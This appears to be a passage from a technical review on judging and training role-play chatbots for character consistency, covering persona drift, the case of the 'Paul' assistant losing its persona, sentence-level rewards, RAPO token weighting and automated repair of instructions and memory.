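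*ArcANE* also includes a score that requires reading the answers for every phase together. The judge checks whether they change in the right direction and by about the right amount. If a chatbot has Harry hesitate every time, its answers are correct for the middle of the story and only half wrong at either end, so the separate scores could look acceptable. Comparing the answers shows that the character never changes.

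A dated profile is therefore a tested way to help a chatbot play a changing character, and it should help a judge too. Ines's profile for her tenth winter could say that she trusts the boatman and nobody else, so a judge would pass her for handing him the key but still fail her for handing it to a stranger. But the experiment varied what the chatbots were told, and didn't test whether a dated profile stops a judge from flagging growth as a break in character.

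#### Separating mood from identity

People also change within a day while their personalities stay the same. In *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a character's traits fixed and track its state separately. The state includes momentary mood, which changes quickly, and sense of purpose and strain, which change slowly. After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much each part of the state should change, given the character's traits.

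Lisa Chen, one of the five personas, is an anxious, introverted film-maker. When her documentary wins a major award, an unaided chatbot has her say she'll be "networking all night". Joy suits the occasion, but Lisa would dread a night of networking. In the corrected version, she is happy, worries about what she could have done better and plans a quiet dinner with close friends. A judge might reject both versions if it treated any cheerfulness as out of character, or accept both if it checked only whether her reaction suited the occasion.

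The scoring formula keeps the two questions apart:

coherence = min(L, (S + M) / 2)

L is the score for fixed traits, S for mood, and M for purpose and strain. The formula takes the minimum, so a convincing mood can't make up for a broken trait. The party-loving Lisa has an L of 0, so by this rule she should have scored 0, but the paper lists 0.28.

To calculate L, the judge gives each trait 1 if the response shows it, 0 if the response contradicts it and 0.25 if neither applies. Then

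L = 0.4 × lowest trait score + 0.6 × average trait score

Qi and colleagues stress that an introvert needn't show introversion in every turn, but their scoring penalises lines that don't show every trait. Suppose Ines has four fixed traits and "State your business" shows two of them. The average is 0.625 and the lowest score is 0.25, so L is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.475. The system rewrites anything with a coherence score below 0.6, so it would rewrite this line even though the line is perfectly good. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, has a grading rule that seems closer to what Qi and colleagues intend. It doesn't require a trait to appear in every conversation, and it doesn't treat a reasoned change of mind as a contradiction in itself.

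The average L rose from 0.95 to 1.00 with the full system. Under the printed formula, an average of 1.00 means that every response showed every listed trait, which seems similar to the templates that Zhang and colleagues criticise. The mood score rose much more, from 0.57 to 0.98. But the unaided chatbots had been told throughout that the character's mood was neutral, so their lower score doesn't show that they couldn't have followed the mood.

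When a response scores below 0.6, a drift corrector rewrites it using the character's traits, its current state and up to three earlier responses that scored well in similar situations. Of 2,185 responses, 61 had severe breaks (scores below 0.3), and the corrector raised 55 of these to 0.6 or more. GPT-4o judged both the breaks and the repairs. Two other LLM judges also preferred the full system's responses to the unaided ones, but no people checked them.

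Qi and colleagues treat a character's traits as permanent, while *ArcANE* follows changes in a character's values over hundreds of pages. If vengefulness were one of Harry's fixed traits, his forgiving the bully would count as drift. Fixed traits seem reasonable for an evening's conversation, but less so for a companion that someone talks to for years.

### Lies, irony and sudden emotion

A line can also seem out of character because the character doesn't mean it. Suppose the boatman has warned Ines about a man in a grey coat who robs lighthouses. That night, a man in a grey coat knocks and says he is lost. "You poor soul," says Ines. "Come in. There's brandy in the storeroom." When he goes to find it, she locks him in and sends the boatman for the constable.

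On its own, the offer of brandy contradicts her distrust of strangers as plainly as the earlier gushing did. In context, her distrust is the reason for the offer. A judge who had read the warning might suspect a trick, but the turn of the key confirms it, and that comes after the offer. The judge may therefore need to see the next few turns as well as the earlier conversation, which means waiting before giving a verdict.

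Irony needs less context. If Ines tells a drenched salesman, "Fine evening for a stroll," the rain is enough to show that she is being ironic. Sudden emotion may need more. If the boatman drowned, Ines might talk for a whole minute, and her profile would be little help in predicting how she would sound. Shin and colleagues give a sincere apology to humanity as an example of Voldemort breaking character, but an insincere apology might suit him well.

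The risk is that judges could use context to excuse almost anything. A generous judge could decide that Ines called the stranger "you wonderful man" because she was plotting against him too. A workable rule would require evidence in the text for such a reading, such as a warning beforehand or a locked door afterwards. Her original conversation with the stranger has neither, so the line still counts as a break in character.

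The usual suggestion is to show the judge the conversation but ask about only one segment. No study seems to have compared the same judge on the same role-play lines with and without this context. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots support people in crisis, tried a related approach. Its prompt supplied the conversation history and asked raters, one message at a time, whether the message was safe and whether it was fit to send. Their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.03 to 0.05, so the researchers dropped the measure.

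That result shows that supplying the history won't make up for a vague question. It might work better to ask whether the line conflicts with Ines's distrust of strangers, and whether anything in the conversation explains the conflict. The result doesn't show that context is harmful, since there was no version without it to compare, and whether a message is safe for a distressed person is a different question from whether it suits Ines.

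### When the character is no longer "I"

Paul was an always-on personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after several automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check for tasks, it told its user that it couldn't reach them on Discord, the chat service they were already using. It also referred to Paul as someone else. The user objected, and the assistant went back to chatting normally.

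Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software around the model, which put Paul's persona in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) only on the first turn of each session. On later turns, the model's input still included everything it had said as Paul, but not the instruction to be Paul.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. A session counted as a failure if the assistant answered a person with an automated acknowledgement, failed to recognise the chat channel or treated Paul as someone else. None of 20 sessions failed when the persona was present on every turn. When it was present only on the first turn and heartbeats followed, 37 of 40 failed, and a single heartbeat was enough to cause failure. But after a conversation with a person that drew heavily on Paul's persona, the assistant did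 not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions, even without the persona in the prompt. Losing the instructions therefore made the assistant vulnerable but did not always cause a visible break.

A return to normal conversation was a poor sign that an assistant had actually recovered. Fraile Navarro asked assistants that had made this return, "who am I talking to right now?" The answers were sorted by whether "I" referred to Paul or Claude.

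| Sessions | Answered as Paul |
|---|---|
| Failed, then apparently recovered | 1 of 18 |
| Persona present throughout | 17 of 17 |

Admitting to being an AI didn't count against the assistant. Assistants whose persona was intact typically said they were Paul and named Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, while most of the others said they were Claude. The categories were revised after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the original categories gave much the same result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17).

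In another test, the user's message left out the name "Paul". None of ten assistants without the persona treated Paul as someone else, and all ten said they were Claude when asked. A line-by-line judge would have found nothing wrong before that question. With only ten sessions, the true rate of visible breaks could still be as high as about 28%. The study also covers only one model and one kind of deployment.

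A lapse from Paul's character may have been especially easy to miss, because a helpful assistant called Paul would answer most messages much as a helpful assistant called Claude would. If the chatbot playing Ines reverted to Claude, "State your business" would probably become "How can I help?", and any judge reading single lines could catch the change. Lapses are likely to be hardest to notice in companions and assistants whose personas are close to the model's ordinary manner.

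A single segment can clearly show a break in character if someone asks the chatbot who it is and it answers "I'm Claude". But ordinary conversation may never raise the question, and raising it could change the rest of the conversation. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by copying the state of a conversation and putting identity questions to the copy. It studies how a programming assistant's persona drifts in long coding sessions. In a fresh chat the model may say it has no preferences, but after a long session it may name Python as its favourite language.

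Developers can also check whether the persona was in the prompt at each turn, which readers of the transcript cannot see. Putting it back at the moment of the test prevented the break in all ten of Fraile Navarro's sessions, and restoring it partway through five others brought Paul back each time. The transcript may also be incomplete. Of the 37 failed replies, the original delivery software would have silently discarded nine, mostly bare acknowledgements, so a judge would have had no line to mark.

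### Reporting several levels together

Shin and colleagues intended their sentence scores to complement ratings of whole responses, and the same reasoning applies to whole sessions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) already follows it, using a judge that answers checklist questions about each response with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" but reads the whole dialogue before scoring consistency of style. The paper leaves qualities that don't apply out of the averages, which avoids giving marks without evidence. However, it then averages the results within broad categories, so a reader has to look at the separate scores to see whether the failure was in single responses or across the dialogue.

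For a 40-turn conversation with Ines, a report that kept the levels apart might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| What the judge examines | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence, with context and a dated profile | Does it conflict with who she is now? | 2 of 240 |
| All replies in order | How many end with "What of it?" | 31 of 40 |
| The whole session | How many facts about the boatman does she remember? | 2 of 5 |
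| A copy of the conversation | Who does she say she is? | Ines |

At the sentence level, this conversation is more than 99% in character. The other rows show that the chatbot repeats itself and forgets details of its visitor's life. Averaging the four rows would hide these failures again, and Wu also argues against reducing such results to a single score for trust or stability. Researchers have used several levels together, but they don't seem to have tested whether developers who get a fuller report find more failures, or fix them sooner, than developers who get one number.

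## Does locating a break help to repair or train a chatbot?

A developer who knows that Ines gushed in her sixth sentence can rewrite that sentence, change her instructions or train the model to stop producing such lines. An overall rating of 2 out of 5 shows only that something needs fixing.

Training has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. With one score per response, training pushes every word in the same direction. If Ines's response scores badly, both "State your business" and "you wonderful man" become less likely, and if it scores well, both become more likely.

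Such scores can still work, because "State your business" will also appear in many good responses and should be favoured overall. But this requires more examples, since most of the variation in the score comes from other sentences. If all sentences contribute equally and independently, the others account for five sixths of the variation in a six-sentence response and fourteen fifteenths in a fifteen-sentence one.

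To show that location itself helps, an experiment has to keep the judge and the amount of training the same and change only where the reward goes, which few studies do.

### Rewards for separate sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, made the case early and came close to a clean test. They had GPT-2 continue sentences from the web that tend to draw out toxic text, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model got a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other got a reward after every sentence:

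reward = toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity. Both versions therefore have the same total reward, apart from a constant, and differ only in which sentence gets the credit or blame.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
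| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The texts were at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so few can have had more than three or four sentences. The same scorer gave the rewards and the final marks, but that was true for both versions.

Their second experiment, on answering questions, is harder to interpret. It used one reward model for irrelevant phrases, another for false sentences and a third for information missing from the whole answer. People found fewer errors of each kind in the resulting answers than in those from a model trained on overall preferences. On overall quality, they preferred the new answers in 30.5% of cases and the old ones in 24.5%, with the rest tied. That is 61 against 49 out of 200 examples, a difference that could easily be chance. The reward models also differed in accuracy. The overall preference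 model picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, while the model for missing information was right in 70.9%.

Later methods often assigned reward to single tokens. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a whole response's noisy reward this finely can amplify the noise, because the reward carries little information about any one word. They first divide the reward among sentences, based on how much it changes when each sentence is replaced with another, and then among tokens. They report steadier training. By their formula, however, every sentence's share has the same sign as the whole reward, so if Ines's response earned a positive reward overall, her gushing would get part of it.

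For personas, the closest example is from Abdulhai and colleagues, who used their consistency measures to reward each turn of a simulated patient, student or chat partner. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%. Their comparisons with ordinary prompting and supervised fine-tuning don't separate the effect of rewarding single turns from the effect of reinforcement learning. Training also reinforces the judge's mistakes, so if the judge keeps marking confessions like Henry's as out of character, simulated patients will learn never to open up.

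The detector in the earlier example, which caught 90% of breaks when 3% of sentences were OOC, wrongly flagged about 1.8 good sentences for every break it caught. That is still far fewer than the 14 good sentences penalised when a whole 15-sentence response is marked down for one break. But the good sentences around a break differ from one response to the next, so their undeserved penalties tend to cancel out. A judge that misreads curt kindness as a lapse may do so every time, so its mistakes may not cancel out.

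### Role-Aware Policy Optimization

*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* describes Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), a 2026 training method for role-play. RAPO keeps one score for the whole response but gives some tokens more weight than others.

1. The model writes five responses to the same profile and scene. An LLM judge scores each one, and its **advantage** (A) is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
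2. The program runs each response through the model twice, once with the profile in the prompt and once without it. At every position, it records the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
3. It calculates the entropy of each set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the model is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. The profile's influence at that position is s = H(without profile) − H(with profile).
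4. If s is between −0.1 and 0.1, the token's weight w is 1. Otherwise w is 1 + min(|s|, 0.2) in a response with a positive advantage and 1 − min(|s|, 0.1) in one with a negative advantage.
5. Training multiplies each token's term in the objective by its weight:

objective = average of w × min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − penalty for drifting from the original model

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clipping limits how much a single update can change it.

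Suppose that without her profile, Ines is equally likely to open with any of four words, which gives an entropy of 1.39. With the profile, "State" has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, so the entropy is 0.94. The difference is 0.45, and "State" gets a weight of 1.2 in a good response or 0.9 in a bad one, the largest adjustments the settings allow.

RAPO compares the model's uncertainty, not the probability of the word it wrote. If the profile moved the 70% probability from "Welcome" to "State", the entropy would be the same and the weight would stay at 1, even though the profile had completely changed the greeting. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

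More importantly for detecting breaks, the weights mark words where the profile affects the model's uncertainty, not words where the character breaks. If "wonderful" is such a word, a bad response loses 10% less for it than for an ordinary word. In a response that scored well despite the gushing, the word could get up to 20% more credit. This is nearly the opposite of penalising a located break, but it is deliberate, because the researchers want to keep the model from becoming bland after failed attempts at characterisation.

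The table shows results on CoSER, judged by GPT-4o-mini. "Equal weights" is GRPO, the standard method that RAPO builds on. Both trained versions also reason about the scene and the character's feelings before replying.

| Model and score | Untrained | Equal weights | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 41.31 | 45.82 | 47.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, character fidelity | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 |
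| Qwen3-4B, average | 42.11 | 45.42 | 47.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, character fidelity | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 31.69 | 43.32 | 44.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, character fidelity | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 |

RAPO raised the average by 1.2 to 2.5 points over equal weights, but the results for character fidelity were mixed. Training with equal weights lowered fidelity for both Qwen models. With RAPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored almost exactly the same as before training and Qwen3-4B improved, but Llama did worse than with equal weights. Five doctoral students also compared scenes from all three models, and RAPO won 55% to 60% of its comparisons with other reinforcement-learning methods.

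The ablations, which remove or change parts of the method, leave the role of the weights unclear. Removing the reasoning step lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 47.74 to 44.65, a larger change than switching from equal weights to RAPO produced. Another test varied how much the penalty was reduced in bad responses. With the usual reduction, the entropy of the model's output rose from about 1.3 to 2.0. With no reduction, it fell, as it did under GRPO. The lighter penalty evidently kept the model's writing varied. A lighter penalty on randomly chosen tokens might do the same, but the main experiments don't include that comparison.

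### Shuffling the weights

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) made such a comparison, though not on role-play. Its main task was turning questions into database queries. Three automatic checks gave separate rewards for using the right format, writing a query that runs and getting the correct result.

For each reward, the model rereads its own response with and without the information behind the check, such as an error message that the table "telefone" doesn't exist. The program measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are at each position. Unlike RAPO's entropy difference, this distance would register a switch from "Welcome" to "State". The token's weight is

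w = 0.5 + 0.5 × (distance at this token / average distance in the response)

Every token keeps at least half its normal weight, and the weights average 1. The reward for a query that runs therefore goes mostly to "telefone".

In the key ablation, Zhai and colleagues kept the weights but shuffled them among the tokens of each response.

| How a 7-billion-parameter model received the rewards | Average accuracy |
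|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 71.55% |
| One shared set of weights for all rewards | 72.56% |
| Separate weights for each reward | 73.15% |
| Separate weights, shuffled | 71.03% |

Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain. The checks and the sizes of the weights stayed the same, so the gain must have come from putting the weights in the right places. But this ablation covers only one model and one task, and the benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In tool calling, the method mostly sped up learning, and in instruction following it lowered one of Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark scores from 55.33% to 53.50%.

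The method also locates omissions. When a response lacked required quotation marks, the weight moved to its opening token, where the first mark should have been. For Ines, the added information could be a judge's note such as "There were no mobile phones in 1880", which ought to change the model's prediction at "phone". A note that she distrusts strangers might affect most of the gushing sentence. But Zhai and colleagues haven't tested rewards from an LLM judge, and no automatic check can settle whether Ines is too friendly.

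### Correcting the training text

Locating a mismatch can also help correct the text a model learns from. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, noticed that profiles summarise a character over a whole novel, while a training scene shows only part of the character. A profile might call Hermione bookish, verbose, encouraging and bossy when the scene shows her only as bookish and encouraging. In a sample of 800 scenes from a Harry Potter dataset, about 70% of the dialogues didn't match the profile in some way.

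They adjusted the profile to fit each scene and added exercises in which the model explains what a dialogue shows about the character, including which lines reveal a particular style. The table shows the average score for following a profile.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.95 | 77.53 |
| Original profiles | 78.34 | 76.89 |
| Adjusted profiles | 79.42 | 78.55 |
| Adjusted profiles and exercises | 80.79 | 78.83 |

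Yu and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant, so more training alone does not explain the gain. When they replaced one of the five kinds of exercise with the same amount of small talk, Qwen's average fell by 0.6 to 1.9 points. But the exercises teach the model what the traits mean as well as where they appear. GPT-4o both wrote the answers to the exercises and judged the final dialogues on the same five qualities, so the models may partly have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of those qualities. A comparison using the same trait labels without references to particular lines would have isolated the benefit of location.

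MiniMax rewrites faulty text before its model trains on it. In *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, two models play a character and a user to produce training conversations. An LLM judge periodically reviews the latest segment for contradictions, confused personas, repetition and formatting errors, and rewrites the parts that have them. The drift corrector that toned down Lisa Chen's party plans works similarly, but on responses rather than training data.

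The corrected segment becomes part of the history from which the two models continue. Models copy patterns from earlier in a conversation, so if Ines's first "you wonderful man" stayed in the history, she would be more likely to say it again. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) lists the rewriting alongside several other steps, including choosing the best of several candidate replies and training on human feedback. Neither account gives a separate result for the rewriting, so its contribution is unknown.

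### Repairing instructions and memory

A developer can also repair a chatbot without retraining the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026) describes a system from November 2026 that records the turn and type of each error it finds, the words that show the error, and the fact or requirement they violate. The system also identifies the part of the chatbot that probably caused the error.

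The cause of a break matters as much as its location. If Ines asks the boatman about his dead wife, the program may never have stored the news of her death, may have failed to retrieve it, or may have included it in a prompt but the model ignored it. Each case needs a different repair. The system can edit the character's memory, its standing instructions or the rules for building each prompt. It tests a repair on the scene that failed and on scenes where the old behaviour was right, so that a repair that stops Ines from gushing doesn't also stop her from being kind to the boatman. It then uses the record of successful and failed repairs to revise its rules for diagnosing and fixing errors.

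Li and Wu tested 50 original characters on five models. For each combination, they ran two 100-round conversations with the system and two without it, for a total of 500 in each condition. An AI played the user in all of them.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies evaluated | 49,824 | 49,793 |
| Bad replies | 6,973 (14.00%) | 2,459 (4.94%) |

The number of bad replies per conversation fell from about 14 to 5. In 600 blinded comparisons, people preferred the new system 294 times and the old one 119 times, with 187 ties. A reply counts as bad if it has at least one confirmed error. The error types, adapted from Role-Play Bench, include faulty formatting, stalled plots and speaking for the user as well as breaks in character, and the published counts don't separate them.

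Li and Wu state that they measured only the effect of the system as a whole. The comparison chatbot had memory and standing instructions but no rounds of testing and repair, so some of the improvement may come simply from trying many edits and keeping those that worked.

Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment and the shuffled weights do show a gain from location, but no persona study seems to have separated that gain from the effects of extra training, extra revision or a better judge. Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of a chatbot with the same judge and the same total penalty for each break. One copy would have the penalty spread over the whole response, another would have it on the sentence the judge flagged, and the third on a random sentence from the same response. To test repairs, they could give an editing program the judge's description of the flaw with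 the right sentence marked, the wrong one marked or none marked, and allow the same number of attempts each time. People who hadn't seen the judge's flags would then mark the breaks that remained.
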